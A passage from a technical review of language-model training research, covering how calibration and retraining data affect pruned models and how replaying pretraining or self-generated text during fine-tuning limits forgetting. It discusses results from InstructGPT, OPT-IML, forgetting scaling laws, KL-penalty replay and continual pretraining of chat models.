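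Training on all of Alpaca gave a perplexity of 736.4 and an accuracy of 35.6%, no better than guessing. He and colleagues blame irrelevant and conflicting examples, which a smaller model has less capacity to absorb. A faulty training run seems more likely. Kim and colleagues also retrained a model on Alpaca after pruning it with LLM-Pruner. Their model, the original LLaMA-7B, reached a perplexity of 17.6 and an accuracy of 61.8%. In the PASER experiments, training on all of Alpaca improved both measures when the model had been pruned with SliceGPT or another method, Wanda. It also raised the GSM8K score of the model pruned with LLM-Pruner from 44.3% to 46.5%, which would be very surprising if that model could only guess at everyday reasoning.

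Selection helped less with LaMini, a set of 2.58 million instructions. After pruning with LLM-Pruner, training on the whole set gave 62.7% accuracy, against 63.8% for the selected part. These comparisons show how much instruction sets can differ, but none included raw text, so they don't show whether a good selection of instructions would beat a similar amount of web text.

*ShortOPD* (2026) tested breadth more directly by leaving one subject at a time out of the retraining prompts for a compressed Qwen3-4B-Instruct, while keeping the number of prompts and training steps the same. Leaving out mathematics lowered the GSM8K score from 62.7% to 8.0% and the score on the harder MATH-500 from 42.0% to 6.0%. Leaving out general instructions lowered both mathematics scores and the quality of open-ended answers, but raised code scores. Instructions on other subjects did little to restore the missing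 skill, so a narrow instruction set has the same weakness as a narrow sample of raw text.

### Choosing what to keep

The content of the calibration data also determines which abilities survive pruning. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, without retraining the pruned models. They used SparseGPT to set 60% of the weights in LLaMA-3.1-8B to zero, each time with 128 calibration sequences of 2,048 tokens. The table gives the percentage of the original model's score that remained, averaged over eight runs. The general tests cover trivia and predicting the last word of a passage.

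| Calibration data | General | Commonsense | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 |
| Wikipedia | 56.4 | 82.0 | 7.1 | 18.6 |
| MetaMathQA (mathematics questions) | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 |
| Equal mixture of four subjects | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

The model repaired with C4 kept the most general ability but almost no ability to program. Repair with mathematics questions preserved mathematical ability but lost more general ability. The mixture, drawn equally from general, commonsense, code and mathematics data, had the best overall average of the four, and its lead over C4 grew from 4.6 points with 30% of the weights removed to 18.8 with 60%. Because the mixture varies in both subject and form of text, its success is better evidence for using varied data than for choosing either web text or instructions.

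Commonsense scores barely changed with the calibration data, but all of the accuracy figures for Vicuna and SliceGPT come from tests of this kind. A model in either experiment could have lost most of its ability to program, and the averages would not show it.

Pruning sometimes includes a form of retraining. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes, whereas Wanda leaves them unchanged. With Wanda, the mixture's lead over C4 at 60% sparsity was only 3.8 points. Some of the effect that Xu and colleagues found with SparseGPT may therefore come from fitting the remaining weights to the calibration data.

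In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) varied the pruning data and the retraining data separately. They pruned instruction-tuned Llama models using passages from books, GSM8K mathematics problems or both, then retrained the models on 1.5 million tokens from Alpaca, GSM8K or both, with a larger model as the teacher. Pruning worked best with the mathematics problems or the mixture. Retraining on Alpaca raised the overall average by 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.005 for GSM8K, and was slightly better even on mathematics.

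Salim and colleagues' explanation is that pruning damages instruction following first. When they removed 30% of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its IFEval score fell from 0.74 to 0.41, while knowledge and reasoning declined more slowly. Some wrong answers on other tests may therefore be failures to reply in the expected format, which training on general instructions can correct even if it teaches no mathematics. However, the gains are very small and come from single training runs. The training software required data in a chat format, so Salim and colleagues did not retrain any of these models on raw text.

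## Mixing pretraining text into fine-tuning data

A single fine-tuning run can include both pretraining text and instruction data. Experiments from 2022 onward show that replaying pretraining text in this way can restore much of the ability a model loses in fine-tuning. Surprisingly, more recent experiments found that general text can also make a model better at the new task.

### InstructGPT's losses and the remedy

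OpenAI ran into the problem while building InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned GPT-3 on requests with answers written by contractors. The contractors then ranked several model outputs for the same request, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict these preferences. Finally, they used a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) to adjust the model so that its answers got higher scores from the reward model.

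Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers over those of GPT-3 85% of the time. But reinforcement learning lowered scores on several public benchmarks. The clearest losses were on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, and on French–English translation. The researchers call these losses an "alignment tax".

Their remedy was to keep training on GPT-3's pretraining text during reinforcement learning. The model then maximizes

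$$E_{(x,y)}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma \, E_{z}\left[ \log \pi(z) \right]$$

In the first part, x is a request, y is the model's own answer and r is the reward model's score. The probability of that answer is π(y | x) under the model being trained and π_SFT(y | x) under the model from before reinforcement learning. The term with β is the KL penalty against that earlier model. The second part is the ordinary pretraining objective with a weight of γ, where z is a piece of pretraining text.

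Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining examples for each of the 256,000 answers the model wrote in training. The table compares four versions of the 175-billion-parameter model. All scores are out of 100. HellaSwag is scored by accuracy and translation by BLEU, and the other two scores measure word overlap with a reference answer.

| Test | Solved examples in prompt | GPT-3 | Instruction fine-tuning only | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
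|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | No | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| | Yes | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuAD | No | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| | Yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| | Yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French–English | No | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| | Yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Mixing in pretraining text raised HellaSwag scores above GPT-3's. When the prompt included solved examples, it also reversed the whole loss on SQuAD and about three quarters of the losses on DROP and translation. Without solved examples, it recovered only about 2 of the 14 points lost on DROP.

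Part of the loss on DROP looks like format specialization. DROP's reference answers are short, such as "25 to 44", and a correct answer in a full sentence overlaps poorly with them. Without solved examples in the prompt, the model with only instruction fine-tuning scored 12 points below GPT-3. With four solved passages, it scored slightly above GPT-3, so it could still find the answers. The PPO model without pretraining text scored only 27.8 even with solved examples, so reinforcement learning had either damaged the skill or made the model worse at copying the answer format from the prompt.

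The researchers trained the instruction-only model for 16 passes over the contractors' answers. They started PPO from a different model, which they had trained for two passes over those answers with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The columns therefore don't show successive stages of one model, and even the version labeled "PPO" had some replay before reinforcement learning began.

In tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, setting the weight of the pretraining term, γ, to 20 or more restored the SQuAD and DROP scores, though higher values also lowered the reward. Making the KL penalty 100 times stronger did not restore the scores. Doubling the length of training lowered both scores to slightly below GPT-3's, even with the pretraining text.

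Contractors liked the answers about as much with the pretraining text as without it, but adding the text lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The 1.3-billion-parameter model gave truthful and informative answers 19% of the time before any fine-tuning, 52% after PPO, and 29% after PPO with pretraining text. The largest model's score fell much less, from 75% to 69%. Web text contains many of the misconceptions that the test covers, so further training on it may have brought some of them back.

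### Pretraining text in ordinary instruction tuning

InstructGPT's largest performance losses came from reinforcement learning, so they are weak evidence about replay in plain instruction fine-tuning. *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tested that case by fine-tuning OPT, a base model from Meta with 30 billion parameters, on about 1,500 tasks phrased as instructions. Some runs used pretraining text for 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of the updates. This text came from a part of OPT's pretraining corpus that the model had seen only once. The training loss covered every token of the pretraining text but only the answers in the instruction data.

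They initially added the text because it made training more stable. They then measured its effect on a set of validation tasks, some from categories missing from the training data. The table gives average scores with zero and five solved examples in the prompt, as well as scores for the two categories that gained most.

| Share of pretraining text | Average, no examples | Average, five examples | Reasoning, five examples | Question answering on new datasets, five examples |
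|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.0 | 57.6 | 20.4 | 58.9 |
| 1% | 45.1 | 58.1 | 26.5 | 59.8 |
| 5% | 45.5 | 59.4 | 28.3 | 63.8 |
| 10% | 45.5 | 59.1 | 27.3 | 61.1 |

With five examples in the prompt, performance on tasks outside the training data improved as the share of pretraining text rose to 10% and declined beyond that. Iyer and colleagues chose 5% for their final models. Without examples, adding pretraining text slightly lowered average performance at every share tested. The difference may be because continuing a document and following a series of solved examples both require a model to pick up a pattern from earlier text, while following a bare instruction does not.

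The gain is modest and uneven. When pretraining text made up 5% of the data, reasoning and question answering accounted for over 70% of the improvement across the ten categories. The reasoning score was also unstable, ranging from 19 to 26 when the researchers changed only the maximum number of examples taken from each dataset. Some of the reasoning score's rise from 20.4 to 28.3 could therefore be chance.

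More pretraining text raised scores on tasks where the model writes an answer, measured by overlap with a reference, but lowered accuracy on tasks where it picks from a list. For example, MMLU scores with no examples in the prompt fell from 41.5 to 39.0 when the share of pretraining text was 5%. Iyer and colleagues attribute these changes partly to a shift in the balance between generation and classification tasks in the remaining data.

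### How forgetting depends on the share of old text

OPT-IML tested one model at a few settings. Bethune and colleagues tried to predict forgetting from the share of pretraining text, the size of the model and the amount of fine-tuning data. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text, then fine-tuned each on 12 kinds of text, including scientific papers, e-mails, law and computer code, in amounts from 300,000 to 30 million tokens. Pretraining text made up 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the mixture. The combinations came to 1,500 runs.

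In every run, the loss on unseen text from the new domain fell at first, then rose as the model overfit. The loss on pretraining text typically rose throughout training. The researchers measured forgetting at the point where the new-domain loss was lowest, which is where a careful developer would stop training.

At that point, this formula fits the loss on pretraining text:

$$L_{\text{pt}} = L_{\text{pt}}^{0} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1 + Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

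The quantities on the right are:

- L⁰_pt, the model's loss on pretraining text before fine-tuning
- D, the number of different tokens in the fine-tuning data
- N, the number of parameters in the model
- p, the share of pretraining text in the mixture, from 0 to 1
- A, a constant that sets the overall amount of forgetting
- α and β, which set how quickly forgetting shrinks with model size and grows with fine-tuning data
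- B, which sets how effective the pretraining text is
- E, a rise in loss that remains even for a huge model or a tiny dataset

The researchers fitted A, B, E, α and β separately for each domain.

In this formula, forgetting increases with the amount of fine-tuning data. A model takes longer to overfit a larger dataset, so it reaches its lowest validation loss later, after moving further from its starting point. A developer who trained for a fixed number of steps might not see this effect.

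The constant E comes from the learning rate. Developers usually lower the rate toward the end of pretraining, which reduces the loss. Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned at a constant rate higher than the final pretraining rate, which undid some of that reduction. They note that this would happen even if the fine-tuning data were all pretraining text.

For scientific papers from arXiv, the fitted values are α = 0.74, β = 0.30, A = 1,523, B = 544 and E = 0.06. With a 1% share of pretraining text, 1 + Bp is 1 + 544 × 0.01 = 6.44. Since 6.44^0.74 is 3.97, the middle term, the only one that depends on the data, shrinks to about a quarter of what it would be without replay. Making the model 6.4 times as large would have the same effect. Using 100 times as much fine-tuning text would multiply the term by 100^0.30, or 3.98, so a 1% share of pretraining text almost exactly offsets that increase.

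The next table applies the formula to 30 million tokens of scientific papers, the largest amount tested.

| Share of pretraining text | Middle term, relative to no replay | Predicted rise in loss, 41 million parameters (nats) | Predicted rise in loss, 1.27 billion parameters (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| 0.1% | 73% | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 0.5% | 38% | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 25% | 0.22 | 0.07 |
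| 5% | 8% | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Bethune and colleagues conclude that mixing in 1% of pretraining text prevents forgetting. That claim is too strong for the smallest model, whose predicted loss still rises by 0.22 nats. The largest model has little forgetting to prevent, because E accounts for more than half of the rise in its loss even without the pretraining text.

Replay helped most in the domains that differed most from the pretraining text. By the same calculation, a 1% share of pretraining text leaves about half of the middle term for Wikipedia but under 4% for DM Mathematics, a collection of generated mathematics problems. Wikipedia resembles the pretraining text, so fine-tuning on it causes less forgetting even without replay.

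The formula's average error is 0.49% of the loss on pretraining text. For a loss of 3 nats, that would be 0.015 nats, which is not negligible when the whole rise in loss is 0.1 nats. When fitted only to models of up to 334 million parameters and datasets of up to 3 million tokens, the formula still predicted the results for larger models and datasets with an average error of 0.83%.

Replay needed very little pretraining text. In one run with a 1% share, the model had seen only about 600,000 tokens of it when it reached the bottom of the U-shaped curve. So few tokens are not always enough, however. When the researchers combined a large fine-tuning dataset with a very small stock of pretraining text, the model saw that text many times and began to overfit it too, so it forgot more.

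Mixing in pretraining text had almost no effect on how well the models learned the new domain. When there was little fine-tuning data, a small share of pretraining text sometimes lowered the loss on unseen text from the domain, mostly in small models, but too large a share raised it.

These experiments used raw text from narrow domains, not instructions. DM Mathematics and Stack Exchange, a collection of forum questions and answers, come closest to instruction data, but the models learned both as running text, with no chat template. The formula therefore applies more to changes in subject than to changes in format, and 1% pretraining text may not be enough when a base model is learning to answer requests.

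### When old text improves the new task

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, at first measured only how well a model learned the new material, not how much it forgot. In the main experiments, they trained 150-million-parameter models on about 4 billion tokens, nearly all from the web corpus C4. Only 4 million tokens came from the target data, which was either Flan (a collection of tasks phrased as instructions), FineMath (mathematics) or StarCoder (computer code).

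In the standard version, the model trained on C4 first and then on the target data. The replay version mixed C4 into the second stage and shortened the first, so the total number of steps stayed the same. The researchers tuned the standard version's learning rate and number of passes over the target data. The model in that version could repeat the 4 million target tokens about 64 times before its loss on unseen target data began to rise.

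Small differences in loss are hard to interpret, so Kotha and Liang converted them into a measure called data efficiency:

1. They trained models with a fixed reference method on 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 million target tokens, and fitted a curve of the form L(D) = aD^b + c to the losses.
2. For each method they wanted to compare, they read off the curve how many target tokens the reference method would need to reach the same loss.
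3. They divided one number of tokens by the other.

A gain of 2 means the weaker method would need twice as much target data to match the stronger one. In the table of gains, the second column compares replay with standard fine-tuning. The last two compare against mid-training, in which pretraining and fine-tuning share one continuous learning-rate schedule.

| Target data | Replay in fine-tuning | Replay in mid-training | Mid-training with the best mixture in both stages |
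|---|---|---|---|
| Flan (instructions) | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| FineMath (mathematics) | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| StarCoder (code) | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

A figure caption in the paper gives 1.87 and 2.06 as the gains for mathematics, but the results sections give them as the gains for Flan. The results sections are almost certainly right, because the paper also reports that replay alone achieves 46.0% of the possible gain for Flan on a logarithmic scale, which matches ln 2.06 / ln 4.80 ≈ 0.46.

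Replay thus helped instruction data most and code least. Flan, the instruction data, is the closest of the three targets to C4, which contains almost no code. Kotha and Liang found that code also tolerated less replay than the other two. But the gains on Flan are reductions in loss on unseen examples, and models this small answer benchmark questions no better than chance, so the result does not show that the models followed instructions better.

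Kotha and Liang tried shares of pretraining text from 25% to 87.5%, far larger than the 1% that limited forgetting in the experiments on scientific papers. A developer may need only a little pretraining text to protect general ability, but a lot to get more out of a tiny dataset.

The learning-rate schedule mattered more than replay. Even without replay, mid-training was 2.8 times as data-efficient as standard fine-tuning for Flan, 6.4 times for mathematics and 9.9 times for code. Few developers can benefit, because mid-training requires a checkpoint from before the final learning-rate decay, and companies seldom release one.

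### Tests on 8-billion-parameter models

Kotha and Liang then tried replay on two models from the Llama 3 family, using tasks they expected to be rare in the models' earlier training. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on WebLINX, a set of human demonstrations of how to carry out requests on websites. Without replay, the model's accuracy was 32.9%. Mixing in general instruction data from either of two public collections improved accuracy by up to 4.5%. This score compares the model's actions with recorded demonstrations, so it does not measure how often the model would complete a task on a live website.

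In the second experiment, they trained the base model Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million tokens of Basque text. Mixing in general text from SlimPajama improved accuracy on a Basque commonsense test by up to 2%. This replay also helped when they used only 40 million Basque tokens.

Each model's replay data resembled the data from its previous stage of training. The web agent had started as an instruction-tuned model, so the researchers gave it instruction data, while the Basque model had started as a base model and was given ordinary text. The web-agent result is therefore not evidence for adding raw pretraining text to a model that already follows instructions.

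Meta has not released the original training data for these models, so the researchers used public substitutes. The results suggest that a substitute need not match the original data exactly, although replay might have worked better with the original. A developer can also use the model itself to generate replay data.

Both gains come from the best of several shares of old data, so they are somewhat optimistic. But a wide range of shares helped in the Basque test. For the web agent, replaying general instructions worked better than replaying demonstrations from another web-navigation dataset. This fits better with the idea that replay keeps the model close to its earlier training than with the idea that it supplies relevant practice.

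Replay also requires more compute. If the amount of target data stays the same and old data makes up a share ρ of the mixture, training takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps. A 50% share doubles the number of steps, and a 75% share quadruples it. This matters less in fine-tuning than in pretraining, since fine-tuning runs are usually short.

### Why old text might help with a new task

Training partly on C4 improved results on the target, although one would expect it to worsen them because it makes the training data less like the target. Kotha and Liang offer two explanations.

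The first possible explanation concerns the start of fine-tuning, when the loss jumps for a few steps before it falls. Mixing in pretraining text makes the change of data less abrupt and spreads the target data over more steps, which gives the model more time to recover. The setup may have made this problem unusually severe. Each step used about 4.2 million tokens, as many as the whole target dataset, so 64 passes over the data took only 64 steps. A few bad steps matter much more in a run that short than in ordinary fine-tuning, which has thousands of small steps. The researchers say that the role of the jump needs more study.

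The second explanation is overfitting, which Kotha and Liang illustrate with linear regression. The regression first estimates 400 unknown numbers from plentiful old data. The true values are slightly different in the new task, which has only a few noisy data points. With fewer than 400 new points, the regression can fit all of them perfectly, including the noise, and its estimate can be worse than a random guess. Adding old data points moves the estimate back toward the old values. This biases the estimate, because the true values have changed, but it removes so much noise that the estimate improves.

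Bethune and colleagues describe replay in a similar way. Training on a mixture with a share p of old text minimizes

$$L_{\text{mix}} = (1-p)\,L_{\text{new}} + p\,L_{\text{old}}$$

The second term penalizes solutions that fit the new data better but the old data worse. Including the request in the loss, as Shi and colleagues did, may work for a related reason.

The regression example shows how replay can help by reducing overfitting, but it does not establish that language models benefit for the same reason. If overfitting were the whole explanation, other remedies for it should work too. A standard penalty on large changes works even better than old data in the regression example, but weight decay, the closest equivalent in language models, did little in Kotha and Liang's experiments. Tuning weight decay without replay improved the web agent's accuracy by less than 2%. One difference is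 that weight decay pulls every weight toward zero, whereas old text pulls the model toward predictions it had already learned.

Replay's benefit also depended on the model's earlier training data. When Kotha and Liang moved three quarters of the code data into the first stage, adding C4 to the second stage no longer helped and sometimes hurt. Mathematics and Flan showed a similar trend. Replay seems to help most when the training data would otherwise change abruptly.

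### Showing the fine-tuning data during pretraining

Mixing some of the fine-tuning data into pretraining can also make the change between stages less sudden. For Flan, Kotha and Liang's best mixture in both stages raised the gain from 2.06 to 4.80. For code, moving fine-tuning data into pretraining added nothing to the gain from replay.

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, studied what happens to such a model when someone fine-tunes it again. Their experiments had three stages:

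1. They pretrained a model on C4. In some runs they mixed in part of the data for the second stage, showing each example at most once.
2. They trained the model on a target dataset, either Flan or a collection of music data, until its loss on unseen examples stopped improving.
3. They fine-tuned it on a different dataset and measured how much its loss on the target data had risen.

The main models had 135 million parameters. In one set of runs, the target was music and the third stage used chemistry text. Seeing more music data in pretraining made almost no difference to the loss on music right after the second stage, but it led to a lower loss after the third. Two models that perform equally well after the second stage could therefore differ in how much they forget during later training.

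The models with early exposure had also seen more music data in total, which could explain the result. To test this, Feng and colleagues gave every model exactly one pass over the music data and varied how it was divided between pretraining and the second stage. Moving more of it into pretraining raised the loss immediately after the second stage but lowered it after the third, so the timing of the data mattered as well as the amount. The researchers conclude that the best division lies between the two extremes. How much to move depends on how a developer weighs performance right after the second stage against performance after later fine-tuning.

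Early exposure also reduced forgetting of instruction data. When Flan was the target and the third stage used chemistry or music, models that had seen some Flan examples in pretraining achieved a better tradeoff between loss on Flan and loss on the new data. They also kept a lower loss on C4. When the order was reversed and instruction tuning came last, models that had seen the music data early forgot less of it during fine-tuning on Flan. Models with 1 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

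Feng and colleagues found little immediate benefit from early exposure, whereas Kotha and Liang found a large benefit for Flan. The difference may come from dataset size. The music datasets had 30 to 300 million tokens, compared with 4 million in the other experiments, and a model overfits a larger dataset less easily. Feng and colleagues also cite work in which mixing the target data into pretraining immediately improved performance on that data.

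Their explanation uses a simplified model, a two-layer linear network. All three stages share some of its features, and only the target data uses the others, the specialized features. The network learns strong features first and leaves weak ones near zero. If pretraining contains no target data, the specialized features stay at zero, and in this model the network can't learn them later. The second stage then has to change the shared features, which the third stage overwrites. If a fraction α of the pretraining data comes from the target, a specialized feature of strength β has an effective strength of αβ. The network starts to learn the feature once αβ passes a threshold, so even a small α is enough if β is large.

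This argument depends heavily on its assumptions. Under them, the third stage never changes the specialized features, so anything stored there must survive. Real datasets overlap more than the argument assumes, and a real network can probably form new features during fine-tuning. The evidence that early exposure protects a skill therefore comes from the experiments, and the theory offers a possible explanation.

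In the small models, combining early exposure with replay (mixing 1% of C4 into the second stage) reduced later forgetting more than early exposure alone, as did using dropout in that stage. In the 1-billion-parameter models, replay protected the target skill less but still helped preserve performance on general text.

All of these results are measured in loss, not answer quality, and Feng and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning or training on human preferences as the final stage. Only developers who pretrain their own models can use early exposure, but those who start from a released model can still use replay.

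## Raw text given to a model that already follows instructions

Web pages and code files resemble the data a base model was trained on, but differ from the data used in instruction tuning. Ordinary training on such text can damage an instruction-tuned model, even when a developer adds the text to prevent forgetting. The same text can protect the model if the added loss only penalizes changes in its predictions. For teaching new facts from raw text, the evidence favors training the base model on the text before instruction tuning.

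### Learning a hardware language

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model from Meta, to write Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. They chose Verilog because the model had probably seen little of it. They trained the model on about 200,000 examples, each pairing a description in words with the code for it. They measured learning by how often the model predicted the right next token in unseen examples. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

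To limit forgetting, the researchers added a second loss, computed on replay text, to the loss on the Verilog data. Llama 3's pretraining data is not public, so for replay they used either pretraining text from OLMo 3, an open model, or text generated by the Llama model itself. For the replay loss, they tried the ordinary next-token loss and a KL penalty against the original model.

Plain fine-tuning taught the model Verilog but lowered its accuracy on the general tests. Adding the next-token loss on OLMo 3's text caused more forgetting than plain fine-tuning alone. A KL penalty on the same text almost eliminated the forgetting, and it worked equally well on the text the model had generated. Marek and colleagues show the scores only in a plot, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences.

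### Why the same text can help or harm

The next-token loss trains the model to predict the OLMo 3 text, which differs from anything Llama was trained on, so the model has to learn a second new distribution alongside Verilog. The KL penalty uses this text only to check that the model's predictions have not changed.

Suppose, for example, that the original model gives "river" a probability of 0.7 and "lake" 0.3 at some point in a text. The next-token loss pushes the score of "river" up by 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 when "river" comes next and down by 0.7 when "lake" does. If "river" comes next in only 40% of such places in the OLMo 3 text, the average push is 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.7 = −0.3, so this loss lowers the score until the model's probability of "river" matches the 0.4 in the new text. The KL penalty compares the model's probabilities with the original model's, which are the same at first, so it has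 no effect until the Verilog training starts to change the prediction.

On text sampled from the original model, "river" comes next 70% of the time, and the average push from the next-token loss is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. The two losses then agree on average. For whole texts x, with the original model's distribution written p₀ and the new model's p_θ, the derivation takes one line:

$$D_{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) = E_{x \sim p_0}\left[\log p_0(x)\right] + E_{x \sim p_0}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

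The first term does not depend on the new model's weights, so training cannot change it. The second is the ordinary next-token loss on text that the original model generated. Minimizing one loss therefore minimizes the other.

However, they agree only on average. Each sampled token still pushes the model one way or the other, while the KL penalty is less noisy because it uses the probabilities of the whole vocabulary. Marek and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the next-token loss on self-generated text to this noise, together with a small batch size.

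### Generating replay text from an empty prompt

Loss masking complicates sampling from an instruction-tuned model, because the model may have learned only to answer requests, not to write them. A developer could supply the requests, but it is hard to know which ones would cover everything the model learned in pretraining.

Marek and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the model only the beginning-of-text token, with no chat template and no request. This imitates the start of a pretraining document, and the model continues with text that resembles one. The first three samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct were the title of a paper on a randomized trial, an account of the origins of Cinderella, and the opening lines of a Python program.

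Bansal and Sanghavi (2025) had already used the same method and derivation in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*. They fine-tuned the base model OLMo-1B on MetaMathQA, which raised its GSM8K score from 1.6% to 29.5% but lowered its average on general tests from 29.5 to 23.6. Mixing in an equal number of documents from OLMo's real pretraining data gave a general average of 24.7 and a GSM8K score of 15.1%. Replacing those documents with the same amount of self-generated text improved both scores, to 27.4 and 26.0%, and using half as much improved them further, to 28.2 and 29.3%.

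Surprisingly, generated text outperformed real text, and Bansal and Sanghavi suggest that this is because the real data was too noisy. But about nine-tenths of the gap in general ability between the best self-generated run and the real-text run comes from one test, BIG-Bench Hard, where the scores were 23.2 and 10.7 respectively. The result is therefore weak evidence that generated text is better in general.

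Text that a model generates from an empty prompt can also reflect its later training. Bansal and Sanghavi sampled from R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and its texts often contained the word "Wait", which it uses when correcting itself. Fine-tuning this model on 32,000 medical examples cut its self-corrections on medical questions from 4.9 to 2.4 per answer. When self-generated text was added to the training data, the model made 4.2 self-corrections per answer, and its average medical accuracy was 52.5% instead of 48.1%. Adding this text also prevented a loss in mathematics, but recovered only one of the 5.6 points lost on a set of hard science questions.

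### Knowledge tests can miss the damage

The three general tests in the Verilog experiment are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, so they do not measure whether the model still follows instructions. *InstructReplay* measures this in a controlled comparison of replay data. It fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on short factual answers about engineering or biomedicine, with several kinds of replay. The table gives the average change in score, in percentage points, and the median length of answers to IFEval prompts relative to the original model's.

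| Replay text and loss | IFEval | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ (code) | MMLU | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −44.9 | −28.0 | −30.5 | −0.4 | 11% |
| Text from an empty prompt, KL penalty | −14.2 | −6.2 | −15.9 | −0.8 | 62% |
| Dataset's answers to general requests, next-token loss | −7.4 | −4.3 | −10.9 | −5.3 | 74% |
| Model's own answers to those requests, next-token loss | −4.0 | −0.3 | −5.7 | −0.9 | 82% |
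| Model's own answers to those requests, KL penalty | −2.6 | −0.2 | −1.0 | −1.3 | 85% |

Without replay, the models lost most of their ability to follow instructions, while their MMLU scores, based on the probability of each option, barely changed. Replaying text generated from an empty prompt recovered about two-thirds of the loss on IFEval. Replaying the models' own answers to 9,600 general requests, written in the chat template, recovered nearly all of it. The models learned the new facts roughly equally well in every case.

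A KL penalty directly stabilizes predictions only in the contexts where it is applied, and its effect on other contexts is indirect. Given an empty prompt, the model writes documents, so text generated this way protects conversational ability less well than replayed conversations do. The advantage of the models' own answers may be somewhat inflated, because the 9,600 requests included instruction following, mathematics and code, which the tests also covered. The comparison also used the same training settings throughout, and these may not suit Marek and colleagues' method.

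The next-token loss did almost as well as the KL penalty here when the model had generated the answers itself. This result fits the derivation and suggests that the noise Marek and colleagues describe comes more from training settings than from a basic flaw.

### Base models and the limit set by capacity

Marek and colleagues ran most of their experiments on small base models that they pretrained themselves. In the simplest experiment, a model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks on three-digit numbers, one after another: addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1,000. Under standard training, accuracy on each old task collapsed as the model learned the next. The forgetting disappeared when a frozen copy of the model generated examples of the earlier tasks before each new stage.

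They also pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. Forgetting was lowest with the KL penalty, whether the text was real or self-generated. The next-token loss was only slightly worse. Even on real text it did not backfire as it had with Llama, because the text came from the model's own pretraining data and the model had no new distribution to learn.

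LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning in this experiment and also forgot more, whereas Biderman and colleagues had usually found that it forgot less. The comparison probably put LoRA at a disadvantage, because Marek and colleagues used the same low learning rate for every method and LoRA generally needs a much higher one. Still, the result shows that a method can learn less than another without forgetting less.

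Replay cannot increase a model's capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which gives a model with 6 million parameters at most 3 megabytes. They pretrained one small model on 20 tokens per parameter and another on 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish with a KL penalty to preserve their English. The first learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second was close to capacity and improved in one language only by getting worse in the other.

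In further runs, they set a target loss on Spanish. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, the small or heavily pretrained models failed to reach it within 100 passes over the data. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, but adding replay reduced forgetting more than adding parameters did. Springer and colleagues' findings on overtrained models are consistent with these results.

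Replay also saved time, because the models could train at a high learning rate without the usual forgetting. A low rate reduces forgetting too, but halving the rate roughly doubles the number of steps needed. Most of these models had at most 46 million parameters, and only the Verilog experiment was at the billion-parameter scale, so these results don't show how close current large models are to their limit.

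### When the raw text is the lesson

In the Verilog experiment, raw text served only to keep an instruction-tuned model from forgetting. Developers also train such models on raw text to teach them a language or recent events. In *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, Li and Lee (2024) trained Llama-2-7b-chat on 1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese and compared it with the original chat model and the base model.

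| Measure | Base model | Chat model | Chat model after Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese prompts answered in Chinese | 79.5% | 1.0% | 83.5% |
| Repeated four-token sequences, Chinese prompts | 79.6% | 10.3% | 55.2% |
| Repeated four-token sequences, English prompts | 84.3% | 8.0% | 13.7% |
| MMLU | 46.5 | 46.6 | 49.1 |
| TruthfulQA, English | 39.0 | 44.6 | 40.2 |
| Toxicity score, Chinese prompts (lower is better) | 24.8 | 0.2 | 5.7 |

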